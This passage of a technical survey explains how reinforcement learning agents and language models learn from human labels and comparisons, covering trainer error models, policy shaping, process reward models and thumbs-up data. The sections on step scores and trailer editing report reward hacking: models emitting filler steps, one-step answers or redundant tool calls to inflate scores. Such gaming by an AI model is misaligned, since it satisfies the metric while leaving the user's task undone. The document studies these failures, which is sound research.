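The labels also determine only the product of β and the gap, so a careful trainer judging two similar moves can give the same labels as a careless one judging two very different moves. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in value, and either change lowers accuracy on a choice from 90 to 75 percent. If a designer multiplies all rewards in a game by ten without changing β, every gap grows tenfold, and a predicted accuracy of 80 percent becomes 99.9999 percent,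 although the trainer is the same. Boltzmann rationality therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, as Boltzmann exploration does, while C does not.

The designer must also choose which values the model assumes people compare. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *partial return*, the reward collected during the behavior, from *regret*, how far the behavior falls short of the best possible. In the center cell of the grid, moving up is worth 9 and moving down 7.29, but neither move earns an immediate reward. The moves therefore have equal partial return, and the model predicts that the trainer guesses. Their regrets differ by 1.71, so at β = 1.386 the model predicts that she is right 91 percent of the time.

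The softmax form of Advise, e^(wΔ), gives the agent's belief about which action is best, based on Δ, a count of labels. It is easy to confuse with a Boltzmann model of the trainer, especially since w is also 1.386 at C = 0.8. Both numbers are the log-odds of being right 80 percent of the time. Erskine and colleagues assume a binomial distribution, which describes repeated tosses of the same biased coin, so more "good" labels make the agent more confident without making the trainer's next label more accurate.

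Evidence from chess counts against a constant error rate. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used several million recorded games and a database of positions that computers have completely solved. A position's difficulty predicted errors much better than the player's skill or the time available. This does not confirm the Boltzmann model, because a position can be difficult even when the wrong move loses the game.

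Some researchers combine the two assumptions. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) uses the Boltzmann formula for people comparing short video clips and adds a 10 percent chance that the answer is random. Accuracy then never exceeds 95 percent, however large the gap. At β = 1.386 and a gap of 5, one wrong answer shifts the odds against the truth by a factor of about 19, instead of about 1,000 without the random answers. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (2021), a set of benchmark tasks, also combine Boltzmann noise with a fixed chance of flipping the answer, and they can give more weight to the end of a clip.

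### Mistakes that repeat

Suppose a trainer with C = 0.7 wrongly believes a move is good and praises it ten times. Advise multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 for each label, which gives about 4,800 to 1 in favor of the wrong move. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that errors may repeat in this way. If the trainer is just repeating her first judgment, the ten labels carry only as much information as one, so the correct odds are 2.3 to 1.

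A simple remedy is to cap the label difference. With a cap of 3, ten "good" labels give odds of 12.7 to 1, so the agent's own experience can outweigh them sooner. Like fading old labels, a cap also discards good evidence from an unreliable trainer whose errors are independent. At C = 0.55, a cap of 3 limits the odds to about 1.8 to 1.

Another remedy is to model the errors separately for each action in each state. Suppose that for one action in ten the trainer has a fixed opinion, which is right with probability 0.7 and which she repeats every time. For the rest she judges afresh each time, with C = 0.7. Ten "good" labels in a row then have probability 0.095 if the action is optimal (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰) and 0.030 if it is not (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰). The odds are only 3.2 to 1, even though fixed opinions are uncommon. They peak at 7.7 to 1 after four identical labels and then decline,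 because the longer the unbroken run, the more likely it is that the trainer is repeating a fixed opinion. Nine "good" labels and one "bad" would give about 880 to 1, since a trainer who changes her verdict is not repeating a fixed opinion. A practical version would also have to allow for accidental presses, which would make the one "bad" label weaker evidence of this.

Boltzmann rationality has the same weakness. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. Boltzmann rationality treats each day's choice as independent, so it predicts route B on the fifth day. Their alternative assumes that the person chooses a whole policy once, with a probability that grows exponentially with the policy's expected reward. Each observed action then changes the prediction for later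 ones, so the model predicts route A.

They tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The new model predicted people's moves far more accurately than Boltzmann rationality did, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. It adapted to a player within an episode of less than three minutes. However, it predicts how people act when the reward is known. A trainer's labels are useful mainly when the agent does not know the values, so the method would need an extra step to infer them.

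People who rate an agent in real time can also be inconsistent. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people rated agents playing a bowling game, searching for treasure and playing hide and seek. Nearly identical situations received very different ratings at different moments. This may be partly random noise and partly a drift in the raters' standards. Advise can average out only the noise, and the ratings alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

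### Praise for near misses

He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, take a middle path between a fixed C and Boltzmann rationality. Their trainer prefers one action in each state but also praises actions close to it. The chance of praise falls along a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve:

P("good") = μ₊ × e^(−d²/2σ²)

P("bad") = μ₋ × [1 − (1 − ε) × e^(−d²/2σ²)]

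Here d is the distance from the preferred action, σ sets how tolerant the trainer is, and μ₊ and μ₋ are her highest chances of praising and criticizing. The small number ε leaves a slight chance of criticism even for the preferred action. Silence takes up the remaining probability. With σ = 1, μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, the model gives these probabilities:

| Distance from preferred action | "Good" | "Bad" | Silence |
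|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

A "good" for one action is then only weak evidence against its neighbors. It favors that action over the next one by 0.90/0.55, or 1.6 to 1, and over an action three steps away by about 90 to 1. The model needs no values, but it needs a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for brightness levels but not for up, down, left and right.

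The algorithm, ABLUF, estimates the trainer's preferred actions with expectation-maximization, averaging over possible values of μ₊ and μ₋, and then adjusts σ to fit the feedback. He and colleagues tested it with 40 people who trained a virtual dog to catch rats. The dog could run to one of six points on each side of the screen. Compared with I-SABL, which assumes that a trainer means to praise only the best action, ABLUF needed fewer steps, caught more rats per step and ended closer to the best policy.

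In a second study, 40 students taught a lamp with ten brightness levels which level they preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. The table gives averages per activity. Discomfort is the squared distance between the current and preferred levels, summed over all steps.

| Method | Discomfort | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| UCB (feedback counted as +1, −1 or 0) | 40.5 | 14.7 |
| I-SABL | 23.2 | 8.2 |
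| Students set the level themselves | 17.8 | 7.9 |
| ABLUF | 13.3 | 6.0 |

ABLUF even did better than letting people set the brightness themselves, because someone who found the lamp too bright often jumped to a very dark setting and then had to work back. It probably did better than I-SABL because its model allows for near misses, and people can hardly tell neighboring brightness levels apart.

Both tasks suited the model, because the actions lay along a line. In the dog game, the chance of catching the rat also followed a Gaussian curve. So He and colleagues ran a simulation with trainers who did not follow the curve. These trainers' chances of praising or criticizing each action were random, except that they were most likely to praise the best action and least likely to criticize it. ABLUF still beat I-SABL and UCB. In another simulation, a version with σ fixed at the correct value did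 better than ABLUF, while versions with σ fixed at the wrong value did worse.

### When the assumed model is wrong

An agent with the wrong model of its trainer can misread even honest feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested the effect of a wrong β. A simulated person gave demonstrations, comparisons or commands to stop, and a robot inferred the reward from five answers. Overestimating β harmed the inference much more than underestimating it.

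With a high β, the model assigns mistakes a very low probability, so a single wrong answer is strong evidence for the wrong ranking. Suppose the trainer wrongly prefers the worse of two actions that differ by 1. With β = 1.386, that answer is 4 times as likely under the reversed ranking as under the true one. With β = 5, it is 148 times as likely. If the trainer never errs, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of the answers at any β, so setting β too low does less harm.

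Griffith and colleagues recommended overestimating C, but their agent received frequent labels and also learned from the task reward. Ghosal and colleagues' robot had only five answers and no other evidence. When feedback is scarce, it is better not to overestimate the trainer's reliability.

Ghosal and colleagues also fitted β by asking people to give feedback on tasks whose reward the robot already knew. In simulation, this helped even when the person was not Boltzmann-rational but too focused on immediate rewards or on the most intense moment of an experience, though not when the person was too optimistic about chance events. In a study with seven people, the fitted β worked better than the default of 1 for demonstrations, which a slippery control interface made difficult, and no worse for comparisons. Fitting β helped most when the robot chose which kind of feedback to ask for. The sample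 is very small, and none of the feedback was in the form of "good" and "bad" labels.

A wrong model of a person's irrationality can matter more than the irrationality itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a robot that knew which bias a simulated person had with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than the differences between the biases did. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she does not see the larger one further on. The robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the two rewards are about equal.

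A robot's mistakes about which options a person had can be even worse. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a person who buys a product in flashy packaging because she could not judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that does not know this learns that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback is the worst answer for the true reward among the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot updates strongly toward the opposite of that reward.

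Small modeling errors are usually less harmful, but there is no general guarantee. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that for tasks with continuous actions, a person's behavior can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction changes the person's behavior at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They also prove a more reassuring result:

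expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures the average difference between the assumed and true behavior, and c depends on a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation example where the condition fails.

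They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play toward the players' actual behavior, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. These results concern demonstrations, so the bound does not apply directly to an agent that counts labels.

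An agent can also avoid committing to one model. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that learned which screws a person considers short. Some people pointed at a random short screw, while others picked the one closest to the boundary, which gives the robot much more information. A robot that kept and updated probabilities for both habits made fewer errors than one that assumed everyone had the same habit. Even when 90 percent of people had the same habit and the robot started by assuming an even split, its performance came close to that of a robot that knew each person's habit. The same approach could let an agent weigh a fixed C against a Boltzmann model, but the simulation assumed that people never change their habits. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*,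 argue that realistic models must be personal, contextual and dynamic, which would rule out that assumption.

### Fitting the error model to people

Recent methods let β vary. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person a separate β and estimates it from their choices between options whose values the system already knows or has estimated. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and give every single answer its own β. A language model reads the question and the chosen answer and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The formula

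β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

then brings β close to 0 for suspicious answers and close to 1 for the rest. The designer tunes the threshold θ and the steepness k on a separate set of questions.

The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. For each question, the training data contained three choices of the biased answer and one of the correct answer. A model trained with the varying β answered 67.6 percent of the test questions correctly, up from 42.4 percent before training. Models trained with a fixed β between 0.1 and 1 fell to about 1.7 percent.

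With a fixed β, if people prefer the biased answer three times out of four, the best-fitting reward for that answer is log(3)/β higher than the reward for the correct one. Changing β changes the size of this difference but not its sign, so it cannot correct the bias. If each choice has its own β, the correct answer gets the higher reward once the β of the correct choices is more than three times the β of the biased choices.

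The method's success therefore depends on how well the language model spots biases. For the 21 types of bias that the model judged with more than 85 percent accuracy, the method improved results by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where the model's accuracy was below 55 percent, the gain was at most one point. The researchers constructed the biased choices rather than collecting them from real people. Because wrong answers outnumbered right ones on every question, reversing all the labels might also have worked, as it does for an agent that estimates C to be below 0.5. Horter and colleagues did not include a negative β among the fixed settings they compared.

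Many current systems still use constants. *MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns from several kinds of feedback, simulates preferences with β set to 5 by hand. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) corrects an automatic evaluator's verdicts using its rates of wrongly reported and missed successes, both measured on a separate set of examples. The paper acknowledges that these rates may vary with the type of task and may shift as the agent improves and reaches new situations, and it proposes estimating them separately for each family of tasks.

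Another option is to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with people who compared short routes of a vehicle that collected coins on its way to a goal. Showing participants the partial return or regret of each route made their answers follow the chosen model closely, but this method requires knowing the reward in advance. Training people to judge by one of these measures also worked. In a follow-up with a new task, however, the trained participants no longer followed one of the models, possibly because the procedure tired them. Rewording the question was easier but helped only in some cases.

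## Critiques as supervised training data

Label counts are of little use where an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, as in a battle between two armies or a half-written proof. The labels can instead be used as training data. Each label becomes an example made up of a state, an action and the word "good" or "bad", and a learning algorithm fits a classifier or policy to all the examples. A label in one state then affects the agent's choices in similar states.

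Which states count as similar depends on how the program describes them. Suppose a soldier in a battle game can attack a healthy enemy or a wounded one, and the trainer marks the attack on the wounded enemy as good. If the description includes the target's health, the learner can learn to prefer wounded targets in battles the trainer never watched. If it leaves out health, the learner has to attribute the mark to some other feature, such as the target's distance, and may apply the wrong lesson to other battles.

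### Practice and critique

Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, used a battle game of this kind, called Wargus, with five soldiers on each side. Their learner alternates between two stages. In the critique stage, a person watches a recorded battle, scrolls back and forth, and marks any action available to any soldier as good or bad, including actions the soldier didn't take. In the practice stage, the agent fights more battles on its own. It then chooses the parameters θ of its policy to maximize

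J(θ) = λ U(θ) − (1 − λ) L(θ)

Here U is the estimated total reward of the policy, L measures how much the policy disagrees with the marks, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the agent ignores the marks, and with λ = 0 it learns only from them. Because the recorded battles come from older policies, the estimate of U weights each battle by how likely the new policy is to produce it, relative to the older policy that did.

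λ sets an exchange rate between reward and feedback, much like the value of a "yes" in reward shaping. But the designer does not have to guess it. The program optimizes the policy for 11 values of λ between 0 and 1, plays some battles with each result, and keeps the best one. Judah and colleagues had found that the best value varied widely with the user, the task and the quality of the marks.

The loss L starts from the idea that the trainer considers a whole set of actions equally good in each state but marks only some of them. Three numbers describe the uncertainty about that set. An action marked good is outside the set with probability ε₊, an action marked bad is in it with probability ε₋, and an unmarked action is in it with probability δ. If π(good) and π(bad) are the policy's total probabilities for the actions marked good and bad, the expected probability that the policy picks an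 action from the trainer's set is

δ + (1 − ε₊ − δ) π(good) + (ε₋ − δ) π(bad)

L is the negative sum of the logarithms of this expression over all marked states. In the experiments, the researchers assumed no mistakes (ε₊ = ε₋ = 0) and set δ to 0.5, which simplifies the loss to

L = −Σ log(1 + π(good) − π(bad)) + constant

Suppose the trainer marks right as good and left as bad in the top middle cell of the three-by-three grid. The expression in the brackets is 1 for a policy that chooses at random, 2 for one that always goes right, and 0 for one that always goes left, which makes the loss infinite. If the trainer marks both up and right as good in the center cell, any split of probability between them gives the same loss, so this loss handles the ties that cause problems for the single-optimum formula.

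The full version also allows different error rates for the two kinds of mark, which Advise's single C cannot represent. With both rates at 0.2, a pair of marks has 60 percent as much effect on an undecided policy as it does with both at zero. The experiments did not use this option, so every mark counted as correct.

The policy scores each action with a weighted sum of 27 hand-written features, such as the target's health and the number of friendly soldiers already attacking it, so a few dozen marks were enough to affect the whole battle. To measure the benefit, Judah and colleagues trained new agents on the marks of four users, the best and the worst performer on each of two maps. The table gives the hit points that the winning side had left, with a minus sign if the agent lost.

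| Map | Source of marks | Number of marks | Score without practice | Score after 100 practice battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | −230.9 | −79.2 |
| 1 | User 4 | 33 | 160.0 | 161.2 |
| 1 | User 3 | 115 | −96.0 | 92.6 |
| 2 | None | 0 | −210.9 | −33.7 |
| 2 | User 1 | 36 | 21.0 | 87.6 |
| 2 | User 2 | 91 | 64.0 | 118.8 |

Without marks, the agent reached only −7.4 on the first map and about 12 on the second, even after 500 practice battles. On the first map, 33 marks from one user led to far better results than 115 from another, so the choice of what to mark mattered more than the number. Practice made up for much of that difference.

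In the user study, ten people taught one system that learned only from their marks, for 30 minutes, and another that also practiced, for 60 minutes. Nine people reached a score of 50 with the marks-only system and six with the combined one. Six reached 80 with the marks-only system and four with the combined one, and two reached 100 with each. Practice had helped in the simulations, but here users had to wait three to seven minutes for each practice session to end, and most gave the marks-only system nearly twice as much advice. After some sessions the new policy was poor and appeared to ignore earlier marks, which frustrated users. They might have done better with the combined system if they could have left during practice, but the study did not test this.

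### Noisy labels in a neural network

Deep Policy Shaping, the method that Wei and colleagues tested on a simulated robot arm, replaces the hand-written features with a neural network and takes labeling errors into account. The network receives the state and outputs, for each action, a number y that estimates the probability that the action is optimal. Nobody tells the network whether an action is truly optimal. It sees only a label that is correct with probability C, so the loss measures how well y predicts the label:

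after "good": loss = −log[yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)]

after "bad": loss = −log[y(1 − C) + (1 − y)C]

With C = 1, this is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. With C = 0.5, the loss is the same whatever the network outputs, so the network learns nothing from the labels, as it should. For values of C between 0.5 and 1, the loss limits the damage from a wrong label. If the network gives an action a 1 percent chance of being optimal and the trainer says "good", the loss is 4.6 with C = 1 and 1.6 with C = 0.8.

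Wei and colleagues write that their loss matches the original policy shaping when states are discrete. Both use the same model of the trainer, but minimizing the loss gives different probabilities from the Advise formula. With C = 0.8, the loss is lowest at y = 1 after a single "good" label, whereas Advise gives 0.8. After 51 "good" labels and 49 "bad" ones, the loss is lowest at y = 0.52, and Advise gives 0.94. The network is therefore too confident when labels are few, but its estimate is more sensible than Advise's when many labels conflict.

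Two additions counter the overconfidence. The network has several sets of outputs on a shared base, and such ensembles usually give better estimates of uncertainty. The agent also clamps each y between 0.5 − β and 0.5 + β, where β = 0.5 × αᵗ at time step t, so the range narrows over time. With α = 0.99997, the lowest value the researchers tried, the range is 0.13 to 0.87 after 10,000 steps, so the labels can favor one action over another by at most 6.7 to 1. After 100,000 steps, the limit is 1.1 to 1. The agent multiplies the clamped values by its own action probabilities, as in the product rule, so the labels' influence fades even if they were right.

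The arm could turn either of two joints in either direction or stay idle, and it earned a reward of 1 for each step it spent very close to the target. A previously trained agent served as the oracle. It approved any action whose Q-value was within 2.5 percent of the best, and it stopped giving feedback after 10,000 steps. The gain of 16 percent from error-free labels was an average over random parameter settings. With the best of ten settings, the gain was 35 percent with error-free labels, 15 percent when 75 percent were right, and 6 percent when 60 percent were right, though the last gain was not statistically significant. DQN-TAMER with its best settings gained 25, 1 and 11 percent at the same three levels of accuracy, so it did slightly better with the least reliable trainer. These best-setting figures overstate the benefit of both methods, because the agent without a trainer did not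 get the same search for good settings. The averages are the better guide for a designer who cannot tune the settings.

Language can also generalize advice across states. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2018), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, trained a translation network to link descriptions of actions in Frogger to the states where they occurred. In a new state, the agent finds the stored sentence that fits best, converts it into action probabilities, and multiplies these by its own. It learned faster than an agent without language on three unfamiliar maps, but the sentences came from a program rather than from people. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, used 1,935 explanations written by people and a version of Frogger that the agent sees as pixels. Their agent averages the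 advice with its own policy, giving the advice less weight as training goes on. It learned a decent policy quickly, while the agent without advice struggled for the first 3,000 games.

### Labels for harm instead of optimality

A trained classifier can also steer an agent that has already finished learning. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, did this in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based adventure games with labels for the choices that involve deception, killing, theft and other harms. The researchers first trained a separate agent for each of ten games to score as many points as possible. They then trained one classifier per harm on other games and combined its output with the agent's policy as the agent played:

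π(a) = (1 − α) × agent(a) + α × classifier(a)

The classifier's distribution favors choices that seem not to involve the harm, and α sets its weight. The paper cites the 2013 policy shaping work for this formula, but the formula is a weighted average, not the product rule. As a result, at α = 0.5 a harmful choice keeps at least half of the probability the agent gave it.

The labels also differ in meaning from those in Advise, since they record, for example, whether a choice involves deception rather than whether it is the best move in the game. In Advise, the labels and the reward are both evidence about which action is best, so the labels can help the agent score higher. In these games, the harmful choice is often the one that earns points. The weight α then expresses how much the designer cares about harm compared with points, so unlike C, it has no true value to measure.

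The table shows the trade-off. Points are a percentage of those available. The other columns are scaled so that an agent that chooses at random scores 100. For the steered agents, the first two columns are averages over agents that each avoid one kind of harm, and the last column is for the agent that avoids deception.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162.1 | 141.8 |
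| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 92.5 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 78.9 |
| Steered, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 70.6 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 64.6 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 105.7 | 98.4 |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Steering clearly reduces the harm it targets, since the deception score falls well below that of random play. The fall in total violations is less impressive, because at α = 0.5 the steered agent commits as many as an agent that picks at random. Part of the reduction may therefore come from disrupting the play of an agent that had learned to earn points through harm. An agent trained with a penalty for harm had about as many violations as the steered agent at α = 0.2 and kept far more of its points. However, steering lets a designer choose or change the target without retraining the agent. Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed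 the sign to steer the penalty-trained agent toward harm, which raised its deception score from 98.4 to 162.1.

The classifiers had a mean accuracy of 88.8 percent, but accuracy can mislead because harmful choices are rare. About 100 of some 20,000 choices involved killing, so a classifier that never flagged killing would be more than 99 percent accurate. The classifier for killing found 94 percent of the cases, but only about 11 percent of the choices it flagged involved killing. Mujtaba and colleagues accept such false alarms because a missed harm is worse. The agent also needs only the relative scores of the available choices, which can be useful even when the flags are not. Still, the trade-off was weaker for killing and fairness, which had few training examples.

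### Labels on steps of reasoning

A language model that solves a math problem step by step fits the same scheme. The state is the problem plus the steps so far, the action is the next step, and a label marks whether that step is correct, whereas a rating of a whole output covers all the steps at once. Since two solutions rarely share more than their first few words, researchers train a classifier, called a *process reward model*, to judge new steps.

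The labels usually stop at the first mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that later steps inherit the error, so their correctness is no longer well defined. If the fourth step of a ten-step solution is the first wrong one, the training data contains three "good" labels, one "bad" label and nothing for the other six steps. Labels in the grid don't need to stop at a mistake, because a good move from a bad cell is still good.

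Labels of this kind can come from people, as in the dataset PRM800K, or from automated judges. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also describes a cheaper method, in which a model continues from a given step several times and the continuations are checked for the right answer. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared these labels with human ones, counting a step as good if at least one continuation succeeded. The two sets of labels agreed on only 61 to 67 percent of steps, depending on the model.

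In Advise's terms, that is a trainer with C of about 0.65, but the errors are not random. A wrong step can look right because a strong model recovers from it, and a correct step can look wrong because a weak model fails after it. More continuations from the same model would tend to repeat these errors. Xie and colleagues therefore had another model discard successes that depended on correcting the step, which raised agreement to between 67 and 71 percent. They then trained a classifier, replaced every label that differed strongly from its prediction, and trained it again. On a test of finding the first mistake, the score rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 with the filtered ones and 57.4 with the replacements. Replacing labels this way assumed that the classifier was right more often than the labels it overruled, and the higher score suggests that it was.

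Human labels may not be necessary. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step to estimate where the first mistake is, then trained a classifier on those estimates. When picking the best of eight solutions, this classifier chose a correct answer 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for an otherwise identical classifier trained on human labels. However, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can still be worse than those from people or from language models acting as judges.

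Picking among candidate solutions resembles policy shaping, since the step labels influence only the choice. Many researchers instead use the step scores as a reward for training the language model, which brings back the problems of reward shaping. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that models trained on the sum of the scores learned to produce many high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem, like the agent that collects more reward by circling between two states than by finishing. They instead scored each solution by its worst step, so that extra good steps do not raise the score. This made training work, but some models exploited the new score by writing only a single step.

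Gadetsky and colleagues used the worst-step rule, but training still collapsed within 50 updates for one model when the scores came from the classifier trained on human labels. With the classifier trained without labels, training ran to the end for that model, though not for every model they tried. They could not fully explain the difference.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found a similar pattern in a model that edits movie trailers. They trained it on a reward for the finished edit plus a language model's score for each turn. At first the turn scores improved the model's tool use. When their weight was held constant, however, the scores kept rising while the model made more and more redundant tool calls and completed fewer tasks. On the longest type of task, the final result was 0.20 with the outcome reward alone, 0.24 with a constant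 weight on the turn scores, and 0.29 when that weight fell to zero partway through training. Deep Policy Shaping fades its labels for a similar reason, because early guidance is valuable even when its source is not reliable enough to follow throughout training.

### Corrections and demonstrations

A "bad" label rules out one action without naming a better one. Suppose an agent has four possible moves, only one of them correct, and tries them in random order while a perfect trainer labels each attempt. The agent needs 2.25 labels on average to identify the correct move, while a single correction such as "go right" identifies it immediately. With the ten actions available to a soldier in Wargus, the average is 5.4 labels. A language model has a practically unlimited number of alternatives for its next step, so ruling them out one by one is not feasible.

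Judah and colleagues' interface let users correct the agent by marking as good an action it had not taken. Users also seem to find such advice more satisfying. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a trial in which people who told the agent what to do rated their own advice as more accurate, and the agent as better at following it, than people who only judged its actions. Krening and Feigh gave two simulated trainers the same knowledge of the best moves. One stated the best move, and the other only said whether the agent had made it. The agent that was told the moves performed better, but it also obeyed its trainer, while the policy shaping agent sometimes did not.

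A demonstration gives an agent a whole series of corrections in advance. One reviewer of the 2013 paper therefore argued that an agent given the oracle's knowledge as demonstrations could start from a very good policy and improve from there, which would make so many labels hard to justify. Griffith and colleagues replied that criticism is sometimes easier than demonstration, and that they wanted to see how much an agent could gain from sparse feedback. They also pointed out that the two kinds of data can be combined, because a complete demonstration converts directly into one label per state.

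On the three-by-three grid, a demonstration from the bottom left corner to the goal gives four "good" labels and wastes none, which supports the reviewer. But it covers only four of the eight cells where the agent must choose, while a trainer who watches the agent can judge what it does in any cell it reaches. The Wargus battles support Griffith and colleagues' argument that criticizing can be easier than demonstrating. Five soldiers act at once and too fast for a person to control well, yet people taught a winning policy in half an hour by critiquing recorded battles.

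## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down as quality labels for language models

A chat user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives a coarser label than someone who checks each step of a solution, because one click covers the whole answer. In policy shaping terms, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities. The model's policy is the probability of each possible answer to the prompt.

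Almost no answer gets a second label, so the training methods use labels to adjust the network that produces the probabilities instead of counting the labels.

### One label or a comparison

Most research on training language models with human feedback uses comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method from 2023, trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on the *log-ratio* of an answer,

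ℓ(x, y) = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π₀ is the model before this training and π is the model being trained. The log-ratio is zero if training has left the answer's probability unchanged and positive if training has raised it. DPO treats β × ℓ as the value of the answer, puts it into the Boltzmann formula for comparisons, and minimizes

loss = −log σ(β [ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rejected)])

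Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability.

Single labels and comparisons carry different information. As *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) points out, two good-or-bad labels yield a comparison only when they differ. If users approve 70 percent of a model's answers to a prompt, two random answers get different labels only 42 percent of the time. A comparison, however, doesn't show how good either answer is. If both answers are wrong, the annotator still has to pick one, and DPO then makes that one more likely relative to the other.

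Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are much easier to gather than comparisons. A comparison needs two answers to the same prompt and a person who reads both, while a chat user already reads the answer and can label it with one click, though that click may not measure quality. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already ask their users for thumbs ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed their method expecting that a larger volume of labels could make up for a weaker signal.

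A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is also a weaker signal than a graded rating. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares models trained with DPO on toxicity ratings from three scales. The effect on toxicity was −0.242 with a five-point scale, −0.225 with a three-point scale and −0.198 with a binary scale, so the five-point scale reduced toxicity 22 percent more than the binary one.

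### Keeping or marking the approved text

The simplest way to use the labels is to keep the approved answers, discard the rest, and train the model to imitate what remains. Suppose the old model wrote the answers and a share p of users would approve a given answer. Among the approved answers, this one then appears with a frequency proportional to π₀ × p. A model that imitates the approved answers perfectly therefore has

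π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × p

Advise with the per-action formula also multiplies by a probability, so it has the same limitation. An answer that 90 percent of users like can gain at most a factor of two over one that 45 percent like.

Fine-tuning on answers that people preferred is still a hard baseline to beat with small models. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned two families of models this way, then trained them further with comparisons. The further training brought virtually no gain for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

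A model can't learn anything from discarded text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an alternative called *conditional training*. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of the training text, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. The model learns to predict the text and the markers together. To generate text, the researchers start with a "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of text that usually follows one.

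Bayes' rule shows what an ideal model of this kind does after a "good" marker:

π(y|x, good) = π(y|x) × P(good|x, y) / P(good|x)

The last factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the target is the same as in filtering. But the model also trains on the bad text, and learns grammar, facts and the features of bad text from it.

Korbak and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, aiming to make them avoid toxic language, personal data and badly formatted Python code. Automatic scorers supplied the labels, rather than people. The average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering beat conditional training only on code style, and it reduced general ability more than any other method in both the code style and personal data tasks. Conditional training roughly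 matched standard training on tests of language understanding but did worse at writing working programs.

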